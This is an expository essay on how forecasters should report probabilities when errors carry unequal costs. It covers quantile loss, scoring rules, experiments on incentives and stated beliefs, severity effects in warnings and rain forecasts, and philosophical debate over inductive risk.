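### Upper bounds on an unknown failure rate

Safety engineers often report a deliberately high number for another reason: they do not know a system's failure rate. Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Call its unknown failure rate θ, and suppose that before testing every value of θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely (a uniform prior). Bayes' rule then gives θ a distribution with density 1001(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰. Its mean is 1/1002, or about 0.10%. There is a 95% probability that θ is below

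1 − 0.05^(1/1001) ≈ 0.30%.

This 0.30% is an upper bound, a high quantile of the uncertainty about an unknown frequency.

The 0.95 quantile is the best estimate of θ when the loss is 19 per unit of underestimation and 1 per unit of overestimation. Raising the estimate slightly increases the loss by 1 per unit if θ is below it and reduces the loss by 19 per unit if θ is above it. Raising the estimate therefore lowers the expected loss until the chance that θ lies above it has fallen to 1/20. In general, if the loss per unit is u for underestimates and v for overestimates, the best estimate is the quantile at u/(u + v). Forecasters call this loss function quantile loss, and Gneiting notes that the quantile is called "value-at-risk" in finance.

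The probability that the next trial fails is the mean of θ, 0.10%. If θ were known, the next trial would fail with probability θ. Since it is unknown, we average its possible values, weighting each by its probability. As a simpler example, suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%. The next trial then fails with probability 0.1%, although a 95% upper bound on the rate would be 0.2%. Uncertainty about θ does not justify raising the probability further, because the average already includes the high values.

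If 100,000 systems all passed such tests and their failure rates followed the uniform prior, about 100 of them would fail on the next trial. An engineer who had reported a 0.30% probability of failure for each system would have predicted about 300 failures.

Weights of 19 to 1 can produce very different numbers, depending on what the grader compares the report with:

| Loss | Best number after 1,000 passes |
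|---|---|
| Squared error against the next outcome, equal weights | 0.10% |
| Absolute error against the failure rate, weights 19 to 1 | 0.30% |
| Squared error against the next outcome, weights 19 to 1 | 1.9% |
| Absolute error against the next outcome, weights 19 to 1 | 0% |

The last number and the bound are both quantiles, because reporting a quantile minimizes expected weighted absolute error. The failure rate can take any value from 0 to 1, so its 95% quantile is informative. The next outcome can only be 0 or 1, and its 95% quantile is 0 because the outcome has a 99.9% probability of being 0. In the earlier example, the weights of 99 to 1 made the 99% quantile the best report. That quantile was 1 because the outcome had only a 98% probability of being 0.

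The bound has two advantages. A standard frequentist calculation, which needs no prior, also gives 0.30%, and the bound depends less on the choice of prior than the mean does. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, the bound falls by about a third to 0.19%, while the mean falls by half to 0.05%. An engineer who wants a number that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed has good reason to publish the bound, provided that she labels it as a bound.

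Neither the mean nor the bound is enough to calculate the probability of failure over a long run of trials. The probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 trials is 1 − 1001/2001, or about 50%. Treating the mean as the known rate gives 63%, and treating the bound as the known rate gives 95%. The correct calculation uses the whole distribution of θ, because the same unknown rate applies to all 1,000 trials. This matters when an assessor has test results per use and wants a probability per year.

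### Point forecasts with unequal costs

The issue arises more often with forecasts of quantities than with forecasts of events. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger showed that when overestimates and underestimates lead to different losses, the best forecast of a quantity is generally not its mean. Suppose the number of beds a hospital will need is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the loss is 1 for each empty bed and 19 for each missing one, the hospital should plan for the 95% quantile, about 116 beds.

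A single number for an uncertain quantity has no fixed meaning, so a planner who says "116 beds" isn't being dishonest. Gneiting quotes the economists Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams, who observe that when asked for their "best prediction" without a definition of "best", some forecasters may report means, others medians, and others quantiles that reflect their own unequal losses.

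In a simulation by Gneiting, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price for 100,000 days. A statistician, who knows how the simulation generates the prices, reports the true mean each day. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist wins on absolute error, with 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist wins on relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast. With the same beliefs, the statistician could have beaten both by giving the best report for each measure, which is 0.455 times the mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error.

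Like Patton, he would either tell forecasters the scoring function in advance or name the feature of their distribution that they should report. For example, a forecaster asked for the 95% quantile can answer honestly, and doing so minimizes her expected quantile loss.

A yes/no event leaves much less room for a cautious report that is also a true statement of belief. Its probability specifies the whole predictive distribution, and the median and other quantiles can only be 0 or 1. If the assessor's belief is 2%, a report of 17% therefore doesn't match any "cautious" feature of the distribution. The planner can make 116 beds a true statement about her beliefs by labeling it a 95% quantile. The assessor can label 17% too, but only by giving the weights behind it, and then she might as well report the 2%.

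### The forecaster's own losses

The unequal losses discussed so far come from the grader. The assessor's own interests can also change the probability she reports, even under a strictly proper score.

One reason is risk aversion. Suppose the assessor believes the probability of an incident is 2%, and the grader pays her $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). If she reports 2%, she gets $999.60 in a quiet year and only $39.60 in a year with an incident. Reporting 5.7% instead would pay her about $3 less in a quiet year and about $71 more in a year with an incident. If she wants only the highest average payment, she should report 2%, but if she dislikes risk, she may prefer 5.7%. That is her best report if her utility is the square root of this fee alone. Risk aversion of this kind pulls reports towards 50%, where the payment is the same whether or not an incident occurs.

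The effect shrinks quickly if she considers the rest of her money. With $10,000 of other wealth and the same square-root values, her best report is 2.1%. Risk aversion therefore distorts a report by a large amount only if the fee is very large or the forecaster ignores her other wealth.

She may also have a stake in the event, a problem Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed in 1988. For small fees, the effect of this stake follows the odds formula, where a is the value to her of an extra dollar if the incident happens and b is its value if it does not. Suppose she owns shares in the developer, an incident would halve her wealth, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has half as much money. The ratio of a to b is then 2, and her best report is 3.9%. Exaggerating the probability gives her a little insurance, because the score then pays her more if the incident happens and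 leaves her poorer. If she had bet against the company and an incident would double her wealth, she would report 1%. She could have these incentives without wishing to mislead the reader.

If her report can influence what others do, she may gain much more by shading it than she loses in score, because the expected penalty for a small departure from her true belief is tiny. Suppose she believes the probability is 6%, and a report below 5% would allow a release that she would profit from. Reporting 4.9% instead of 6% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.011², which costs her 12 cents of the $1,000 fee.

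Concern for reputation can also move a reported forecast toward the consensus, since an error may be less damaging when others made it too. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites a 2013 finding by Nakazono that governors on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, tended to forecast close to the previous consensus.

Blame can also weight the two outcomes unequally if a board checks forecasts selectively, so that even a strictly proper score rewards overstating the risk. Suppose the board grades the assessor by the Brier score, but checks her forecast after every incident and after only one quiet year in ten. She effectively faces weights of 10 to 1, and her best report is 17%. If the board checks only after incidents, b is 0 and her best report is 100%.

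Meteorologists call the extreme case the forecaster's dilemma. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, quotes Sebastian Lerch and colleagues as saying that if forecasts are evaluated only after a catastrophe, "always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". In Taggart's example, an agency compares two rain-forecasting systems by squared error, but only for hours with at least 20 mm of rain. Under this comparison, a system does best by forecasting the average rainfall for such an hour, even when such an hour is very unlikely. Including the hours in which either system forecast 20 mm does not help, because raising a forecast to 20 mm then gets that hour counted. Taggart's solution is to evaluate every hour and put more weight on high-rainfall decision thresholds.

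Fear of blame can also lower the reported probability. Colleagues who lose a month to a needless precaution will complain in most years, whereas an incident may never happen. An assessor who expects ten times as much trouble from a false alarm as from a miss would report 0.2%. A reader who doesn't know which error she expects more blame for can't tell whether to adjust her number up or down.

### Experiments on incentives and stated beliefs

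These predictions assume that people work out the best report. Experiments show that incentives distort stated beliefs, but not always as the theory of risk aversion predicts.

One approach is to measure each person's distortion and correct for it. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first asked people to report on events with known probabilities and paid them according to Brier's quadratic score. This showed how each person's reports differed from the true probabilities. The researchers then asked about the performance of stocks, where they did not know the participants' beliefs, and used each person's earlier reports to infer those beliefs from the new ones.

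The 93 participants saw known probabilities from 5% to 100%. The right answer was 50% in 5% of cases, but participants gave that answer in 15.3%. After the correction, their probabilities for the stocks came closer to adding up as probabilities should, but did not add up fully. Like the formula for p above, the method inverts the adjustment, but it uses a measured map instead of known weights. It also has a similar limit, because if a person answers 50% to several different known probabilities, the method cannot identify which belief led to a later answer of 50%.

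An earlier study, *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001), was more reassuring. It found that participants tended to report their true beliefs under the quadratic score. But they also judged well when paid a flat fee, so it isn't clear how much of their honesty was due to the score.

Another approach is to pay forecasters in a way that removes the effect of risk aversion. Under the binarized scoring rule, a forecaster wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of winning the prize should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under this rule.

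The researchers told undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, such as 3 in 10, that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one. The students then moved a slider to report the probability of red, for a chance to win $8. Each student answered ten such questions. Since the instructions gave the correct answer, the researchers could count any other report as false. They told every group of 59 or 60 students that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, and varied only what else the students learned about the payment.

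| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the known chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description in words of how the draw worked | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of the students who did not see them were truthful on all ten questions, compared with 15% of those who did. False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, and when students saw the incentives, these reports were more likely to be shifted towards 50% than towards the nearer end of the scale. Another group learned the chances only from feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds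 to 34.2% in the last two.

Danz and colleagues found no relation between students' attitudes to risk and their tendency to report falsely. They suggest that some students could not combine the two chances of winning, and that others wanted a decent chance whichever urn came up. One student explained that a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize in either case. The calculator reduced false reports, which fits the first explanation, but many remained. When another group chose among the same pairs of chances without a forecasting task, most did not pick the best pair.

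The assessor would find such a trade tempting. If she honestly reports 2%, she has a 99.96% chance of the prize in a quiet year and about a 4% chance in a year with an incident. Raising her report to 10% changes these chances to 99% and 19%. Her overall chance falls by only 0.64 percentage points, from 98.04% to 97.40%.

However, the experiment does not show how large the pull would be at 2%, because the students never saw a known chance below 20%. The pull was stronger at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%. A student also has less reason to protect a stated probability than an expert who will have to defend it in public.

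The distortion also occurs under other rules and when the probabilities are unknown. Under the ordinary quadratic score, showing people the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. Danz and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people estimated their chance of coming first in a four-person contest. Men rated their chance about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did when the payment numbers were hidden, but the gap was only 4 points, and not statistically different from zero, when the numbers were shown. A researcher would therefore have drawn a different conclusion about confidence. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

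This is in some tension with Patton's advice to tell forecasters the exact scoring rule in advance. Forecasters who have to fit imperfect models need to know the rule, but the students only had to repeat a number, and a table of payoffs distracted them. A grader could publish the rule and tell the assessor that an honest report gives the best expected score, without showing the payoff for every possible answer next to the box where she enters her probability. Students who read only a verbal description of the mechanism did about as well as those who knew nothing about it, which suggests that this much disclosure does little harm.

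## Whether people raise probabilities when the stakes are high

People may shift a probability estimate because the event would be very harmful, even when nobody will grade the estimate or pay for it. In 1994 the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people who are unsure of a probability lean towards the error that would do less harm. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, gives the example of a person whose colleague is in hospital with meningitis. If she underestimates her own chance of catching it, she may seek treatment too late, while an overestimate leads to some worry and a check-up. If the colleague had a cold instead, it would hardly matter which way she erred. If Weber is right, people will give higher probabilities to more harmful events even when the evidence is the same, a tendency called the severity effect.

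High stakes could affect the assessor's 2% estimate in several ways. The thought of a serious incident might have made it seem more likely to her before she settled on 2%. She might believe the probability is 2% but write 4%. Or she might write "2%" or "unlikely", and her readers might interpret it as a higher probability because the incident would do so much harm.

### The poisoned orchard

Radiographers have overestimated the chance that a lesion is malignant, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather. Either the harm or the rarity of these events could explain the errors, because very harmful events tend to be rare and people overestimate low frequencies whether or not the event is harmful. To separate these explanations, a test has to hold the probability fixed and change only the harm.

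Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, used pictures of an orchard to test whether people raise probabilities when the stakes are high. People recruited online saw grids of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. They estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she picked at random. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, others that they were sour. Everyone saw the same three grids, in which trees with bad apples made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the orchard. Harris's doctoral thesis describes the same experiments in more detail and adds two that the article left out.

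The table lists the thesis's seven studies. The last column gives partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the difference between groups accounts for, after setting the other factors aside.

| Study | People analysed | Difference between groups | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | The same | 4% |
| 3 | 227 | The same, with new colours and proportions | 2% |
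| 4 | 61 | Bomb may hit a city or empty fields | 0.1%, not significant |
| 5 | 110 | The same, with a grid over the map | 0.4%, not significant |
| 6 | 192 | Farmer can or cannot protect his daughter | 3% |
| 7 | 205 | Debris may hit a town or wasteland | 2% |

People gave slightly higher estimates when the apples were poisonous than when they were sour. The test statistics imply an average gap of about 5 percentage points in the first study and about 3 in the next two. People who read about sour apples had almost nothing at stake, but they overestimated by more than this gap, putting the chance at 13% on average when the true figure was below 5%. The answer scale had five-point steps, so nobody could have reported 2%.

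In the story used in Studies 4 and 5, a bomber short of fuel had to drop its bomb over a river that ran through either a city or uninhabited fields. Severity made no difference to people's probability estimates. Harris suspected that this was because nobody in the story could control where the bomb fell. On Weber's account, an underestimate does harm only if it leads someone to make a worse decision, so people have no reason to raise or lower their estimates for an event that nobody can control.

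Study 6 tested this idea. Both groups read about poisonous apples, but one was told that the farmer could do nothing more to protect his daughter. The other was told that he was considering an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted the participant's estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except for the grid that was almost entirely poisonous. Fear alone would not explain the difference, because both groups read about the same possible death.

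Study 7 provides weaker evidence. It varied both severity and control in a story about a training site for pilots, and the interaction between the two was not significant. The thesis reports a significant effect of severity when the estimate could influence the decision and no significant effect when it could not. However, the F value it gives for the first comparison, 2.51, is too small for the 5% significance level it claims. A separate test of the whole predicted pattern did support Harris's explanation.

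Better-known research on unrealistic optimism suggests the opposite, since in many surveys people rate bad events as less likely to happen to them than to the average person. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues argue that the usual method produces this result even when nobody is optimistic. Suppose that 6% of people will get lung cancer and that everyone knows their own future. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% circle +3 and the rest circle, say, −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like optimism although everyone is right. In five studies that controlled for such artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

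They also explain why people might overestimate rare events without any motive. Probabilities cannot go below 0, so random errors in estimating a rare event tend to pull the average estimate up towards the middle of the scale. This could account for some of the 13% in the sour orchard, but it would affect the poisonous orchard equally.

### Reading the same words

Readers may also interpret the same words as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. In 2011 Harris and Corner asked people to put a number on the chance of a sea-level rise described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People gave higher numbers when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. Because the rise was the same in both versions, the rarity of severe events cannot easily explain the difference.

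Rarity and tact both made earlier studies hard to interpret. People expect severe events to be rare, which by itself should lower the number they attach to a phrase such as "a slight chance". Tact can have the opposite effect. If a doctor says that a patient will "possibly" develop a grave condition, the patient may suspect that the doctor is softening bad news and read "possibly" as "probably". In 1990, Weber and Denis Hilton ran experiments that tried to allow for rarity. They found a reliable severity effect with one set of medical scenarios, in which the most severe case involved a decision about whether to have a flu injection, but not with scenarios in which a doctor only predicted an illness. Harris notes that this fits his finding about control, though he made the connection after the fact.

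Sirota and Juanchich reported in 2012 that people interpret numerical probabilities, as well as vague words, as higher when the outcome is severe. A reader may therefore take a report of a 2% chance of a severe outcome to mean a higher probability than the assessor intended. A communicator who expected this could compensate by choosing a milder phrase for a severe event, and severity would then lower the stated likelihood.

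### Weather forecasters and the risk matrix

Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, tested whether communicators raise or lower the likelihoods they report when an outcome is more severe. They recruited 363 people, mostly forecasters and other weather staff, through meteorological organisations in Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam. The Indonesian sample also drew on a state college of meteorology, and the median age of the Indonesian pilot group was 21, so it probably included many students.

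The participants issued warnings using a risk matrix designed by the World Meteorological Organization. Its four rows give the likelihood of an impact, from very low to high, and its four columns give the severity, from minimal to severe. A forecaster picks one cell, and the cell's colour, from green to red, sets the level of the warning. The researchers described an impact, such as damage from heavy rain, and gave its likelihood as a numerical range, such as 20–40%. Since the column already shows how severe the impact would be, a forecaster doesn't need to choose a higher likelihood to convey its severity.

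In the pilot study, each participant judged 64 or 80 combinations of impact and likelihood. The main study used 16 scenarios, most of which required one warning three days before the weather event and another one day before. The participants also read warnings already on the matrix and gave their best estimate of each likelihood as a percentage.

| Country | Pilot: higher row for more severe impacts? | Main study: higher row for severe impacts? | Warnings turned back into numbers: higher for severe impacts? |
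|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No (113 people) | Yes (84) | Yes, at all four likelihoods |
| Philippines | Yes (37) | No (32) | No |
| Vietnam | Not included | Yes (74) | Yes, at all four likelihoods |
| Malaysia | Not included | No (23) | Only at medium and high |

The overall effect in the main study was significant, with a partial eta squared of 17%, but the countries differed sharply. The effect was stronger in the Philippines than in Indonesia in the pilot, but weaker in the main study. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language mattered in the main study, because the Malaysian and Philippine surveys were in English. But the Philippine pilot was also in English, and it produced a clear effect. A more serious problem is that the email inviting Philippine forecasters to the main study mistakenly disclosed the research questions, so some of them may have guarded against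 the effect.

Another difference between the surveys could also explain the reversal. In the pilot, only the Philippine version listed rainfall amounts alongside the impacts, with larger amounts for more severe impacts. In the main study, the Indonesian and Vietnamese versions also listed rainfall amounts, while the Malaysian version was about river flooding. The effect appeared wherever forecasters saw rainfall amounts, except among the Philippine forecasters who may have known the hypothesis. The amounts may have made the difference in severity more vivid. But the studies weren't designed to test this, and with so few groups the pattern could be due to chance.

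Liefgreen and colleagues place some weight on two further results. First, 79% of participants in Vietnam, 61% in Indonesia, 52% in Malaysia and 47% in the Philippines gave higher ratings overall for severe impacts than for minor ones. The last two figures are weak evidence, since random variation alone would produce nearly 50%. Second, in every country, participants who judged an impact to be more severe also tended to place it in a higher row. But participants chose the row and column with a single click, so anything that made a scenario seem more serious could have affected both. Forecasters may have been aiming for a particular colour, although the researchers' additional analyses suggest that this was not the main reason.

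Choosing a row also took judgement. In the UK Met Office's guidance, 10–30% is very low, 30–50% is low, 50–80% is medium and anything above 80% is high. A range of 20–40% falls across very low and low, and 70–90% falls across medium and high. The researchers used such ranges partly to make the task ambiguous. A forecaster who chooses the higher row for a severe impact may only be choosing between two rows that fit equally well. This doesn't show that the same forecaster would raise a clear 2% to 4%, and no range in either study went below 10%.

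Rarity might also explain the choice of row. A 40% chance could reasonably count as high for an impact that normally has a 20% chance, and low for one that normally has a 60% chance. Severe impacts are rarer, so forecasters might rate the same percentage higher for them without favouring the less harmful error. Liefgreen and colleagues cite unpublished 2024 work by their own group in which only the consequences of the event changed, and report that people still chose stronger words for the severe version.

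The first of two warnings could influence how people judged the second. In some scenarios, the final forecast was for a high likelihood of a significant impact, but the forecast three days earlier had been for either a minor or a severe impact. Indonesian and Vietnamese participants chose a higher row for the final warning when the earlier forecast had been severe. This is not clear evidence of bias, because they may have been right to do so if the earlier forecast was still informative. Issuing two warnings did not increase the severity effect.

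The effect was larger when participants turned warnings back into numbers, with a partial eta squared of 35%. The people who chose higher rows for severe impacts did not allow for the possibility that the warning's issuer had done the same. If one forecaster raises the likelihood of an impact from "very low" to "low" because the impact is severe, and another then reads "low" as a higher percentage for the same reason, they have raised the likelihood twice without new evidence.

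Few participants endorsed this approach. The researchers showed them a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood and asked how they would warn of a severe impact that was equally likely. Participants could change only the column, which showed impact, or also move up a row to a higher likelihood. Only 19% in Indonesia and the Philippines, 17% in Malaysia and 32% in Vietnam chose to move up. Their answers had no detectable relation to what they had done in the main task (the correlation was 0.03). This suggests that participants were not following a deliberate policy, although Liefgreen and colleagues caution that they had not optimised these questions for testing self-knowledge. When rating how often they would use each approach, however, only 23 of 179 participants said they would never move up a row.

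The studies compared severe impacts with minor ones, so they don't show whether the likelihoods for severe impacts were too high or those for minor impacts were too low. Unequal losses also wouldn't always raise the ratings. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that a red warning is expensive and disruptive, which could make forecasters understate a likelihood that would trigger one.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

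Checking for overstatement requires a record of forecasts and outcomes. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected about 169,000 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. The forecasts covered 42 locations over 14 months and were made up to nine days ahead.

The company's most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, but it rained only 5.5% of the time after that forecast. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. The average same-day probability was 23.2%, while it rained on 18.0% of occasions. The gap was larger from April to September (8.6 percentage points) than in the rest of the year (2.9 points).

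The calibration figures show that the company overstated small chances of rain, but not why. A popular explanation is that it did so on purpose, because people resent getting wet unexpectedly more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. That would make the forecasts loss-adjusted reports. Bickel and Kim suggest that the software was the cause instead.

The company's forecasters set probabilities indirectly, by changing a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". An algorithm then made the smallest change to the underlying variables that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, and the software seemed to treat all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore bias probabilities at the low end of the scale without intending to.

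The errors also fit poorly with a fixed weighting of missed showers against false alarms. Under the odds formula for loss-adjusted reports, raising 5.5% to 20% implies that a missed shower counts about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm. With the same weighting, it should have rained only about 26% of the time after a 60% forecast, but forecasts in that range were well calibrated. The company might still have exaggerated only the small chances, reasoning that people who hear 60% will take an umbrella anyway. But this explanation would also have to cover the eight-day forecasts, which were too high by 5.2 points on average, the same as the same-day ones, even though human forecasters rarely changed anything more than six days ahead.

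Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise with 12.8 million forecasts from 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They compared The Weather Channel with the public National Weather Service (NWS) and with CustomWeather, a commercial supplier. The table shows the average forecast minus the frequency of rain, in percentage points, for The Weather Channel and the NWS.

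| Days ahead | Weather Channel, October–March | Weather Channel, April–September | NWS, October–March | NWS, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| 2 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −3.1 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| 7 | −5.0 | −4.3 | n/a | n/a |
| 8 | +2.3 | +2.8 | n/a | n/a |

The Weather Channel's average forecast was too low from three to seven days ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of overstating rain. CustomWeather, which also has customers to please, gave averages that were too low at every range. Part of the contrast with the Weather Service comes from how the Weather Service's website displayed forecasts, so the contrast is weaker evidence of a commercial motive. The site showed no figure for a 0% chance of rain and usually none for 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

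Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so the bias in low forecasts may not have disappeared. In the warm season, it rained after 84% of The Weather Channel's one-day forecasts of a 70% chance of rain, so some of its higher probabilities were too low.

The company did deliberately alter its forecasts in one way, by avoiding 50%. It believed people would take that number to mean that the forecasters did not know, so it was adjusting for how people would read the forecast, not for the harm a wrong one would do. Bickel and colleagues object that 50% was a strong statement, because it was more than twice the usual frequency of rain. The policy also made the forecasts worse. Eight days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance of rain on more than a fifth of the occasions that turned out dry.

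### Separating belief from report

The Weather Channel's record cannot show whether anyone at the company believed the chance of rain was 5% when it forecast 20%. The matrix studies are better evidence here because the researchers told participants the likelihood. Unless participants distrusted the range they were given, the shift was in the row they reported rather than in how likely they thought the event was. When participants converted warnings back into percentages, the shift was in how they interpreted the warnings.

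In the orchard experiment, it is harder to tell whether the two groups formed different beliefs or reported the same belief differently. The grid stayed in view, so both groups had the same evidence. Harris leans towards the view that their beliefs differed. The participants who contacted him afterwards wanted to know only how accurate they had been, which would be odd if they had exaggerated on purpose. He also cites a 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the other side's limit. Their estimates were too optimistic, even though the other side never saw them. Some participants trusted their own estimate even after the other side had revealed its true limit, and concluded that their opponent was lying.

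But that experiment concerned prices, and the person in the orchard study was advising a farmer whose child might die. Such an adviser might believe the probability was 5% but say 10% to make sure the farmer built the fence. Researchers could test this by having participants advise the farmer and also bet privately on the colour of a randomly chosen tree. If severity raised the probability they gave the farmer but not the one implied by their bets, they would be exaggerating. If it raised both, asking them to be honest would not remove the effect, because they would already be reporting what they believed.

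## Whether forecasters or decision makers should weigh the losses

Many philosophers of science think that experts should consider the harm an error would do before they draw a conclusion, even though it seems to be a mistake to give an event a higher probability because it would be terrible. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965. Their opponents answer that experts should say how likely the hypothesis is and let the people who act on it weigh the losses.

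### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
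4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough to detonate it.

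The cost-loss model supports Rudner's claim that the required strength of evidence depends on the losses. The assessor is 98% sure that there will be no incident. Reader Two, whose threshold is 5%, needs to be only 95% sure of that to skip the precaution, but Reader One needs to be 99% sure. Whether 98% is enough to accept "there will be no incident" therefore depends on who will act on it.

Rudner thought scientists already made these value judgments, often without noticing, and that objectivity required them to say precisely which ones they had made. He did not want them to quietly bend their conclusions. He also set aside the familiar points that scientists have prejudices and choose their topics by what they value, because a critic can treat both as external to scientific method.

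### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine probably contains no active virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would not help, because it would be too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

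Rudner had anticipated this argument. A scientist who settles on a probability p, he argued, has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports a degree of confidence of p, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about degrees of confidence. He admitted that his own view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, it would be hard to put into practice, and it looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without probabilities. He wrote that these difficulties might defeat his view, but that Rudner's would still fail.

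Jeffrey's reply works better for holding a belief than for publishing one. A skater can think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and act on that, without accepting any proposition about how confident she is. But publishing a forecast of 2% is an action, and it can do harm if the number is wrong.

If readers believe the published number and compare it with their own thresholds, the best number to publish does not depend on how much harm each error does, so Rudner's argument does not apply to that choice. The honest report minimises every reader's expected loss, so the assessor should report 2% whether she cares more about One or about Two. Accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is different, because the answer that suits One is wrong for Two.

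If One ignores every probability below 5%, an honest forecast of 2% will leave One unprotected, so the assessor may be tempted to report 6%. She could instead report 2% and tell One that the precaution is worth its cost. If One listens, this protects One without misinforming Two.

### Coarse scales and hedged claims

Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These advisers often have to fit their beliefs into a prescribed form, such as a scale with a few categories. Steele argues that choosing the category involves a value judgment.

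Suppose that the assessor's form accepts only multiples of 10%. Her probability of 2% is closer to 0% than to 10%, and reporting 0% would also give her a better expected Brier score. But a report of 0% would lead One to skip the precaution, adding 1 to One's expected loss, while a report of 10% would lead Two to take it, adding 0.6 to Two's. To choose well, she has to weigh these losses. If she counts every reader's money equally, she should report 10% when she has one reader of each kind, and 0% when she has ten readers like Two for each reader like One.

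The form causes this problem, and letting her write in a number would remove it. But her belief may be too vague for an exact number. If she can say only that the probability is between 0.5% and 3%, she needs something besides the evidence to settle on 2%.

One response is to report the vagueness too. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid value judgments by hedging their claims until no reasonable doubt remains. They can keep a range of readings throughout the analysis instead of choosing one, repeat the calculation with several models, state a doubtful assumption as a condition ("if there is no safe dose, then ..."), or, in the extreme case, say that they do not know. Betz thinks that claims hedged in this way can be as certain as the facts that coal burns and that Africa is larger than Australia, which policy makers rely on without question. His model is the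 guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its report writers, which distinguishes six states of knowledge and recommends a type of statement for each, from an admission that scientists understand a process poorly to a full probability distribution.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who has done much to revive Rudner's argument, had already objected in 2009 that a scientist still has to judge that her description of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Douglas argues that deciding the remaining doubt is too small to matter is a moral judgment. Betz seems right that some doubts are too small to matter to anyone. But hedging gives readers less information. If the assessor reports "between 0.5% and 3%", Two knows to do without the precaution, but One can't decide. "Between 0.1% and 10%" is more likely to be correct, but neither of them can decide from it. How far to hedge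 therefore depends partly on what readers need to decide. Their needs affect how much the assessor tells them, but give her no reason to push the estimate up or down.

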